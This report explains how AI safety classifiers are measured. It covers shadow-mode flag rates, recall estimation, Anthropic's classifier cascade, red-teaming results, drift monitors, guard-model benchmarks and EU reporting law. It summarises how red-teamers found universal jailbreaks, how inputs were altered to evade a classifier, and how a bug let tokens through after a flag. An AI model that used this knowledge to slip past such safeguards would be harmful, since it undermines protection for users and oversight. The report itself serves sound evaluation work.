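3. A log records each score and verdict, with the time and the classifier's version.
4. After a set period, the developer calculates the flag rate and the cost of running the classifier.
5. Reviewers read some of the logged exchanges and decide which verdicts were right.
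6. If the results meet standards that the developer set in advance, the classifier starts blocking or rerouting requests.

A shadow-mode log can't show how users would react to a refusal. Some would rephrase the question, which gives the classifier another exchange to classify, and others would give up. In shadow mode, a conversation also continues after the classifier would have stopped it, so it can produce several flags where a live classifier would have produced one. The flag rate may therefore change at launch even if users still want the same things.

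### What the flag rate tells you about false positives

The developer can read the flag rate straight from the log, but to calculate the false positive rate, someone has to decide which exchanges were harmless. The two rates are related:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The flag rate is a weighted average of recall and the false positive rate. It is therefore an upper limit on the false positive rate for any classifier that does no worse than chance, meaning one that flags at least as large a share of harmful exchanges as of harmless ones.

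The prevalence of harmful exchanges determines how close the false positive rate must be to the flag rate. The false positive rate is lowest if the classifier catches every harmful exchange, because harmful exchanges then make up as many of the flags as possible. This table shows the possible range of false positive rates for a flag rate of 0.05%.

| Prevalence | Lowest possible false positive rate | Highest possible false positive rate |
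|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.049% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0% | 0.05% |

When harm is much rarer than flags, the flag rate is a good substitute for the false positive rate. This doesn't hold on a test set that is half harmful, where a classifier that flags 45% of items and does no worse than chance could have any false positive rate from zero to 45%.

The limit also applies only to the traffic as a whole. If 1% of queries are about chemistry or biology and these account for all the flags, an overall flag rate of 0.05% means the classifier flags 5% of them. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 likewise did not show the flag rate for biologists.

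### Anthropic's figures from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two measurements of this kind for its classifiers that block content about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The earlier one is in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

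According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, the 0.38-point increase in refusals came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounted to 19 extra refusals, and was not statistically significant. The true increase may still not have been negligible. Anthropic used symmetrical error bars, so if the interval around 0.38 points includes zero, it also includes 0.76 points, or 7,600 extra refusals per million conversations.

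A paired comparison might have given a clearer answer. If the team ran the same 5,000 conversations with and without the classifiers, and the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.000004. (The result would be less clear if Claude wrote a new answer each time, because some of its own refusals would then vary by chance.)

The second measurement comes from the successor system, which Cunningham and colleagues ran in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries. They don't report the number of queries, but a month of traffic to a widely used model is presumably enough to make sampling error very small.

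Anthropic's summary of the successor describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The difference is small if harmful queries are very rare, but neither document includes an estimate of how rare they are.

The 87% drop in the same summary, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The first figure is an increase in refusals per conversation, for classifiers that covered chemical weapons. The second is a flag rate per query, for a system that covered more kinds of weapon and guarded a different model. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. The successor's rate is about 32% lower than that.

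### How a cascade keeps both refusals and costs low

The successor is a cascade, with a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one:

1. An activation probe scores each exchange while Sonnet 4.5 is writing its response.
2. If the score passes a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a safety classifier.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%, and refuses if the result is too high.

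The probe can escalate many harmless exchanges because each one uses only a little extra computation and isn't refused as a result. In the shadow deployment, it escalated about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 exchanges per million. The second stage flagged only 500 of those and cleared the other 99% or so.

Like Google's rolling attention probe, this probe averages over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token is less likely to stop a harmless response. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on averages over 16 tokens and penalised confident mistakes heavily. The live version uses a running average.

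You can largely reproduce the paper's roughly eightfold saving in compute from the published figures. In an earlier version of the cascade, a model that used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier screened all the traffic and escalated about 10% of it. This took about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. The new version screens traffic with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5%, so its total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

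The headline 40-fold saving compares the new system with the team's own exchange classifier, which ran on all traffic and cost 50% more than the 2025 design. Compared with the 2025 design, the saving is about 29-fold. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving, because switching to an updated second-stage classifier had already cut costs by a factor of three. Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

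A cascade can make misses harder to find. The second classifier never receives a harmful exchange that the probe passes, so the log contains no second classification of it. A developer could check for these misses by sending a random 1% of the unescalated traffic to the second classifier. At the escalation rate above, this would add 9,450 exchanges per million to the 55,000 that the second classifier already receives. The check would still not detect harm that both classifiers miss.

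### Why the thresholds came from a public chat dataset

Before measuring refusals on their own traffic, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier used alone would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They don't explain this choice, but it gives every candidate the same refusal rate on that dataset, so the one that stops more attacks is better at that rate. It also doesn't require anyone to read customers' conversations, and outsiders can obtain the same dataset.

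Classifiers set to the same refusal rate on WildChat refused less often in production, and by different amounts. The 2025 design refused 0.073% of production queries and the exchange classifier 0.038%, so WildChat overestimated their refusal rates by factors of 1.4 and 2.6 respectively. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers did at the same WildChat rate. A developer can use a public dataset to compare candidates early on, but needs live traffic to find out how often users will get refusals.

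### Attack resistance needs its own test

A classifier can have a low flag rate whether its protection is excellent or very poor. To measure protection, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions.

In the 2025 study, red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on a prototype (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless queries to be practical, and the 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a later version, so the two results don't describe the same system. Anthropic tested the later version on 10,000 synthetic attacks, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared to 86% without the classifiers. In a public demonstration that followed, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a model protected by classifiers,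 and one team found a universal jailbreak.

For the newer systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
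| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Earlier cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

The cascade with the probe refused more queries than the two systems above it. Its vulnerability rate was the lowest, but that rate rests on one success in about 1,736 hours of red-teaming. If its true rate were the same as the 2025 design's, red-teamers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed half the target questions and the payment rules before testing the last two systems. The results are good evidence that this cascade is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the other systems.

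The table also can't show how many attacks succeed in real use. Red-teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, although the 569,000 attempts had produced none.

### Why recall is hard to see

Suppose a classifier flags 500 of one million exchanges. Reviewers read all 500 and find that 80 are harmful, so precision is 16% and the false positive rate is about 0.042%. To calculate recall, they also need to know how many harmful exchanges are among the 999,500 that the classifier passed.

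Reviewers read a random 2,000 of the roughly one million unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share that could still be harmful is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is about 1,500 exchanges. Since the classifier flagged 80 harmful exchanges, its recall could be anywhere from 80/1,580, or 5%, to 100%.

Finding one harmful exchange among the 2,000 would still leave recall very uncertain. The best estimate would be about 500 missed exchanges and a recall of 14%, but the 95% interval for recall would run from 3% to 86%.

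Reviewers can establish a higher minimum recall by reading more unflagged exchanges, but this is slow. To show that recall is at least 50%, they would have to read about 37,000 unflagged exchanges without finding any harm. To show that it is at least 90%, they would have to read nearly 300,000. Only 80 harmful exchanges have been found so far, so even a very small rate of harm in the unflagged traffic would lower recall substantially.

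### Reading near the threshold and planting known cases

Missed harm is more likely among exchanges that the classifier almost flagged, so the reviewers could take the 5,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores and read 1,500 of them. Suppose 15 are harmful. Each exchange they read represents 3.3 in the group, so the group contains about 50 harmful exchanges, with a 95% interval of 28 to 82.

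The result lowers the upper end of the range to 74%, because with at least 28 misses, recall can be no higher than 80/108. The lower end is still 5%, because it depends on how much harmful traffic gets low scores, and only the random sample provides evidence about that. If a classifier gives low scores to a whole type of harmful request, reading requests near the threshold won't find those misses.

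Scores from a second classifier can widen the search. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Exchanges that one classifier scores high and the other low are therefore good candidates for review.

The developer can also plant exchanges it knows to be harmful. Testers send them through ordinary accounts, and they are marked in the log so they don't count as real traffic. If the classifier flags 285 of 300, recall on planted cases is 95%, with an interval of about 92% to 97%. If real harmful exchanges were equally easy to detect, the 80 the classifier caught would imply only about four misses.

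In this example, though, the reviewers have already found 15 misses near the threshold, so the planted cases must be easier than the real ones. A developer who relied only on planted cases would have reported 95% recall when the true figure was at most 74%.

Even cases that are easy for a classifier can reveal faults in the system around it. Sharma and colleagues received a report of what at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the response, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. In a test of the classifier alone, this case would have counted as a success.

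### Who can read the conversations?

Reviewers who read 37,000 unflagged exchanges will see people's medical questions, work documents and private worries, even though nothing in them looked suspicious. Users of a therapy chatbot or a law firm's assistant may have been promised that nobody would read their conversations. Developers can more easily justify reading flagged exchanges, which is one reason they usually know more about a classifier's precision than its recall.

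Privacy also affects what a classifier learns. Sharma and colleagues collected harmless training examples from contractors instead of using production data. Cunningham and colleagues later suggested that training data more representative of production traffic could improve the classifiers.

Removing names and addresses before review, as in OpenAI's replays of old conversations, helps protect privacy, but unusual details can still identify someone. Redaction can also remove information that reviewers need, such as where a person works, which may affect whether their question about a pathogen is worrying.

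A language model can label the exchanges so that people read only a few of them. Reviewers then need to check some of the exchanges labeled harmless, or the model's misses will go unnoticed. Letting users opt out of review protects those who care most about privacy, but it makes the sample less representative, and people planning to misuse the product would have a good reason to opt out. If deletion rules leave a developer with only the scores, it can compare flag rates later but can't run a new classifier on the old text.

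### Estimating errors without new labels

Since reading traffic is slow and intrusive, developers also want automatic warnings that a classifier's accuracy has changed. The flag rate is an unreliable warning because it can stay the same while recall falls sharply. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 10,000 exchanges a day, including 10 of the 12 harmful ones. A new kind of misuse then adds 30 harmful exchanges a day, all of which the classifier misses. The flag rate is still about 0.5%, but recall has fallen from 83% to 24%. The flag rate can also rise when accuracy hasn't changed, because a news event can produce a burst of false flags like those from Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

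In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) propose estimating the classifier's errors from its internal states. They label a set of exchanges under the operator's written policy, then train two small probes, one to predict when a "safe" verdict is wrong and one for "unsafe" verdicts. Two probes worked better than one in all 60 of their comparisons, because a missed harm and a false flag are different kinds of mistake.

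Each probe gives a probability that a verdict conflicts with the policy. If four passed exchanges have error probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, their average, 12%, is the estimated share of wrong verdicts among them. The system can also reverse any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. In tests on three classifiers and two datasets, this caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed.

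Reversing verdicts can increase false positives. In the case with the largest gain, the share of safe items that the system blocked rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. That rate may be reasonable on a dataset with many harmful items, but on a product with almost none, the system would refuse about 88,000 safe exchanges per million.

To test the method as a warning system, Sandoval and Topcu added a new category of harm to a stream of ordinary test items, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran this test ten times for each of ten categories. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the items. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no change.

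About 420 items from the new category would have arrived before a typical alarm. An 11.5% share is also more than 1,000 times a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, so the experiment doesn't show that the monitor would detect a rare but serious new form of misuse. A simpler monitor that compared the classifier's scores over time also detected all 100 changes, slightly later but with no false alarms in the 90 unchanged runs.

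The more distinctive benefit is repair. After an alarm, the operator labels a few hundred recent items and retrains the probes without changing the classifier. This restored performance to within a set tolerance in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels. Unlike the warning, the repair requires someone to read and label new exchanges.

The error estimates are reliable only while the probes work on current traffic, and a shift in that traffic can make both the probes and the classifier wrong. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced new categories one after another, the last one set off no alarm in two of five sequences. The method also requires access to the classifier's internal states, so customers of a hosted moderation service can't use it. All the shifts in the study were artificial, and a language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the policy labels.

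### Watching for shifts in scores and disagreements

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied monitors that need only the classifier's scores. The main one uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 scores with a fixed set of reference scores. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each set that falls below that value, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the latest ones are, the gap at 0.2 is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap passes a threshold.

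Leong ran 800 simulations with four classifiers and five kinds of shift. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of them, meaning that it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came after about 40 items on average. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every simulation, so all the failures were false alarms.

The task was easier than real monitoring, because each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong acknowledges that this tests whether the monitor can detect a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. When shifted items made up only part of the stream, their share had to reach about 20% before the monitor detected the change in at least 80% of runs.

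Ordinary variety in prompts can set off the same alarm. When Leong tested the monitor on harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similar mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. A developer should therefore set the threshold on its own traffic, after checking that the traffic isn't already abnormal.

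Leong also tested disagreement between classifiers as a warning sign. A second classifier scores each input, and a large difference between the two scores raises an alarm. With Llama Guard as the second classifier, this method flagged 75.5% of 49 inputs altered to get past the first classifier, compared with 12.2% of inputs with random alterations of the same length.

Leong concludes that disagreement between the two classifiers is a sign of attacks aimed at one of them, but does not detect unusual traffic in general. If users start asking about a new kind of harm that neither classifier recognises, both will give low scores and agree. A developer that uses disagreement to look for attacks still needs another method to detect gradual changes in what users ask.

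### What do 26 days without a verdict show?

A monitor that raises no alerts is hard to interpret. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, followed one such case under rules fixed in advance. Wu's tool reads the reports that an AI agent system produces and looks for internal errors that have turned into believable but false content. Five fixed rules screen each report, and a language model checks any report that a rule flags. The tool isn't a safety classifier, but the question of when to trust its verdicts is the same as for one in shadow deployment.

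Wu wrote down the conditions for leaving shadow mode before reading the shadow data, and the rules for analysing live results before reading those. This stopped the tool's builder from choosing a favourable standard afterwards. On its first run, before the official test period, the tool raised a false alarm about star ratings that legitimately repeated across about ten sources. Wu corrected the rule the same day. The tool then ran for 26 days in shadow mode and 12 observed days in live use without issuing a verdict.

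If each day is an independent trial, then after 26 days without an alarm, the tool is unlikely to raise a false alarm on more than about 11% of similar days. The corrected rule also stopped misfiring on the star ratings during those 26 days.

When the tool raises no flags, its precision is zero divided by zero, so Wu reports it as undefined rather than as 100%. Recall is also uncertain, because either there was nothing to catch or the tool missed it. In offline tests, the tool had recognised all six examples of known faults but none of four new kinds. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left nothing in the reports for it to find.

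Under Wu's conditions, a tool could leave shadow mode after either a confirmed correct verdict or a period with no verdicts. A tool that could never flag anything would have met the second condition. Shadow deployments of safety classifiers therefore need a recall test with known harmful cases, because a classifier with no working connection to the traffic produces no false positives.

Wu's project had two faults in its connections. Before going live, Wu discovered that the setting meant to activate the tool's verdicts never reached the program, so switching it on would have changed nothing. On the first live day, another fault kept the verdicts from affecting the system's quality scores. The tool had no verdicts to deliver, so its output looked the same with or without these faults. Planting an error that should have lowered a quality score would have exposed both.

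## Who should measure, and what should be published?

Only the company that runs a product can test a classifier on all of its traffic, so outsiders have to take the company's word for the figures that matter most to users. One response is to leave measurement to developers, and another is to rely on shared tests that outsiders run. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a research field should own and govern its measurement tools.

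### What only developers can do

No outside laboratory could have found that Anthropic's cascade flags 0.05% of queries, because the measurement required a month of customers' conversations. Developers also know their classifier's version, policy and threshold, and can repeat a test within hours of an update.

There are good reasons not to publish the test material, which may contain users' private conversations or show attackers what the classifier misses. Later models may also be trained on published prompts, which Young suggests may explain why Qwen3Guard did worse on new prompts.

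None of this justifies withholding counts of right and wrong verdicts. Developers also choose which results to announce. Anthropic, for example, updated Fable 5's classifiers in July and August and did not give both error rates for either update.

### The case for a common test

If every developer picks its own datasets, policy and threshold, readers can't tell whether one classifier is better than another or only had an easier test. Bassani and Sanchez (2024) argue in *GuardBench* that the lack of a standard benchmark makes results hard to compare across publications. They put together 40 datasets and released software that runs any guard model on them in the same way.

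Outsiders can also publish findings that a seller of guard models has little reason to look for. Bassani and Sanchez found that a general-purpose language model of similar size, with no extra training, was competitive with the specialised guard models.

The case for outside measurement is strongest for comparisons between companies. A developer can run its own paired test of whether version 2.4 of its classifier beats version 2.3, although readers would still have to trust the result.

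### GuardBench and its leading company

The main account of GuardBench's public leaderboard comes from IBM, whose models lead it. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places when the leaderboard opened in 2025. The four best scored about 85% or 86%, while the NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, not IBM, created the test, and five of its datasets were new.

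The scores are F1 averages over six groups: English prompts, English conversations, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Two thirds of the average therefore comes from languages other than English. This helped IBM's models, which did well in all five languages even though IBM had trained them only on English data. MD-Judge, an open guard model, scored about 86% on both English groups but between 66% and 72% in the other languages, and came 11th. It would have come fifth in a ranking based on the two English groups alone, which would be the more useful ranking for a company with only English-speaking users.

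IBM presents the result as confirmation that its models generalise, and one of its researchers notes that they did well on benchmarks the team had not tried. But 35 of the 40 datasets already existed, and IBM's article doesn't mention checking for overlap with the training data. It also gives no false positive rates.

Other tests have been less favourable. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, which included several newer competitors, Granite Guardian ranked fifth of 14 models by recall, fourth by F1 and second by accuracy. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which came third on GuardBench, caught only about half of the harmful prompts in Young's test. Young also found that it could be made to write harmful content instead of blocking it, a failure that F1 doesn't measure.

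The GuardBench ranking can still be correct, because the tests used different prompts and labels, and most of the labels in Harsh and colleagues' comparison came from Perspective scores. A shared test shows which model did best on it, but a deployer still has to judge how closely the test resembles its own product.

### Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA

Artificial Analysis ran each guard model in its 2026 comparison on 7,232 prompts from three open datasets. It states that there is "no common standard" for evaluating these models, although Bassani and Sanchez set out to provide one two years earlier.

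| Dataset | Prompts | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real prompts from a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 harmless prompts that use alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones |

The headline figure is the unweighted average of the three datasets' F1 scores. This stops ToxicChat from dominating, but one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. The three F1 scores also aren't directly comparable. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on both sets would have an F1 of 0.89 on XSTest and 0.56 on ToxicChat, because toxic prompts are much rarer in ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by also publishing recall and the share of safe prompts allowed.

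The paper's main finding is that no guard model is best for every product. Some caught more harm than others but also blocked more harmless prompts. For a clinical tool, the paper suggests giving recall on clinical harms more weight than average F1. It also reports how long each model took on 450 prompts, since a slow classifier delays every request.

NVIDIA was a partner and had several models in the comparison. Artificial Analysis states that it worked independently, but its article doesn't give the terms of the partnership. Readers can look for uneven treatment in the published prompts. Models from NVIDIA, Meta and Alibaba ran with their makers' own instructions or built-in formats. IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard need a policy from the user, so Artificial Analysis wrote one for each, though their makers might have written better ones. This difference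 follows from how the models work and isn't evidence of favouritism, but it makes a close result between the two groups hard to interpret.

Artificial Analysis describes the work as less than a full benchmark launch. It covers single text prompts, and the company wants future tests to include conversations, tool use, images, and policies supplied at run time.

Mozilla.ai has tried to prevent bad comparisons through software. Its registry, described in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, ranks two scores in the same column only if they have the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and testing program. The entry for NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety* model shows why separate error rates are useful. The model has an F1 of 0.89 on WildGuard's data, but false positive rates of 26% on XSTest and 67% on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The entry includes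 a warning about possible contamination for one dataset, but it lists every dataset revision as "unspecified", so the software could treat scores from different revisions as comparable.

### Ten requirements for a tool that a field owns

Hartmann and colleagues begin with the problem that researchers depended on Perspective API, a tool those researchers did not control. They would not be satisfied with a common benchmark that one company could change or shut down. They set out ten requirements for any replacement of Perspective API.

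| Technical requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric behind every result, and fix a version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where it stops being suitable |
| Context | Accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Give a score that reflects how far people agree, instead of the model's confidence |
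| Languages | Test each supported language and report it separately |

| Governance requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any vendor, and separate from the systems it grades |
| Transparency | Open the model weights, training data and annotation rules to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define the concept with the people it affects, and preserve their disagreements |
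| Accountability | Have independent auditors check the tool continuously, and publish the findings and fixes |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that the tool survives the loss of any one funder |

Some of these respond to faults that users could easily have missed. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation left this out. Jigsaw also scaled the scores to a dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 did not mean that 80% of such comments on a real forum would be toxic.

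The existing alternatives fell well short of the listed requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data and so reflects Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Hartmann and colleagues judge that OpenAI's moderation service fails on reproducibility and validity because its categories are fixed and its "latest" version can change, although OpenAI also labels dated versions. Guard models such as Llama Guard do better on context because they accept a written policy, but whoever writes the policy then decides what counts as harmful. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements.

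Validity is the harder of the two to achieve for guard models that anyone can download, because someone has to show that a model's verdicts under the written policy match the concept the research team wants to measure.

The list was written for toxicity classifiers, though Hartmann and colleagues consider seven of the ten requirements general. Some of those seven still fit other classifiers less well. For example, publishing the weights of a classifier that guards against biological weapons would let attackers test prompts on it privately for as long as they liked. A field could own the test and the labelling rules for such a classifier without owning or publishing the classifier itself.

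Parts of the plan are already in use elsewhere. In the lm-evaluation-harness, an open program for testing language models, contributors raise a task's version number whenever a change would affect results. Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta, moved in 2022 to MLCommons. MLCommons is a non-profit whose working group on AI risk includes companies, academics and civil society. Perspective could have been transferred in a similar way.

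Funding is the weakest part of the proposal. A toxicity classifier needs new tests as language changes, but grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues want three academic associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, to set up a permanent working group with its own funding, but they do not estimate the cost. They also have not built or tested a replacement.

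### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has had access that public evaluators lack. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July update and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement doesn't describe the tests, give the number of attempts or mention whether CAISI measured false positives. It is also Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, so readers learn from it that CAISI ran tests but very little about the results.

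Anthropic has promised to give government partners early access to models and safeguards, along with computing power and help from its staff. The promise covers models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It is voluntary and doesn't commit anyone to publishing error rates.

The company is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would reflect how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. This would help companies and governments decide which reports are urgent, but it would not measure how often a classifier errs.

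### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on their content moderation. Under Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, these reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The duty has applied since 17 February 2024, and the European Commission expects a report at least once a year.

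Article 15 doesn't require platforms to report the classifier's version, the test set or the prevalence of harmful content, and it doesn't define accuracy. Suppose a platform's software removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 5,000 of the removals, and 2,000 appeals succeed. The platform could report an error rate of 2%, as a share of removals, or 40%, as a share of appeals. Neither figure counts the harmful posts that the software missed or the wrongful removals that users never appealed.

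Common templates have since made the reports more uniform. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has a section for automated tools and indicators of their accuracy. Companies had to collect data for the templates from 1 July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic evaluation of data quality after the change, and covers the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Outsiders can use the reports to look for gaps and inconsistencies, but they can't rerun a platform's classifier to check its figures.

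Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate, and that omitting precision and recall is increasingly hard to justify. He doubts that the basic reports will ever include these metrics, but thinks closer scrutiny of the largest platforms might lead to their disclosure.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. After a postponement in 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 15 doesn't require providers to state the version, test set or prevalence either. The Act does require a technical file that identifies the system's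 version and describes the test data, but that file is for the authorities, not the public.

Neither law was written for chatbot safeguards. The DSA covers services that carry or host what users post, and a classifier that screens an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to count as a high-risk system in its own right. A company could therefore comply with both laws without publishing anything about how often such a classifier is wrong.

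### An outside auditor with a private test

The disagreement is mostly about who may see users' conversations, whether test prompts stay secret, and who pays. Developers and outside evaluators could both get much of what they want if an independent auditor brought its own private test to the developer's premises.

The auditor would write the prompts, have experts label them under a stated policy, and run them on a named version of the classifier. The same prompts would go to several developers. Because their policies differ, the comparison would use only prompts that every developer's policy treats the same way, and each developer could get a separate score for the rest.

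| Material | Developer | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | Yes | A redacted sample, read on site | No |
| The auditor's prompts | No | Yes | Only after retirement |
| The classifier | Yes | Can run it but not copy it | No |
| Version label and test date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counts of right and wrong verdicts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The auditor could confirm the flag rate from the logs without reading anyone's conversations. They could estimate precision to within about five percentage points by reading a random sample of 400 flagged exchanges. They would have to estimate recall mainly from the private prompts.

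The developer could still cheat or make mistakes. It might give the auditor a stricter classifier than the one its customers use, so the auditor should also send some of the prompts through ordinary accounts and compare the verdicts. The prompts might also be logged on the developer's computers and later end up in the training data, so the auditor would need a machine without logging and would have to replace some prompts each round, while keeping enough old ones to compare results over time.

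Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to data and premises. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the Act's most significant answers to platform disclosures that nobody can verify, and notes that critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations. Auditors would have to rerun the accuracy measurements themselves, because only confirming that a platform had reported a figure would add little.

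An auditor paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to be lenient if it wants next year's contract. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose the auditor. This would partly provide the independence and spread of funding that Hartmann and colleagues ask for, although they would probably also want researchers and affected communities to help companies and auditors write the policy behind the labels.
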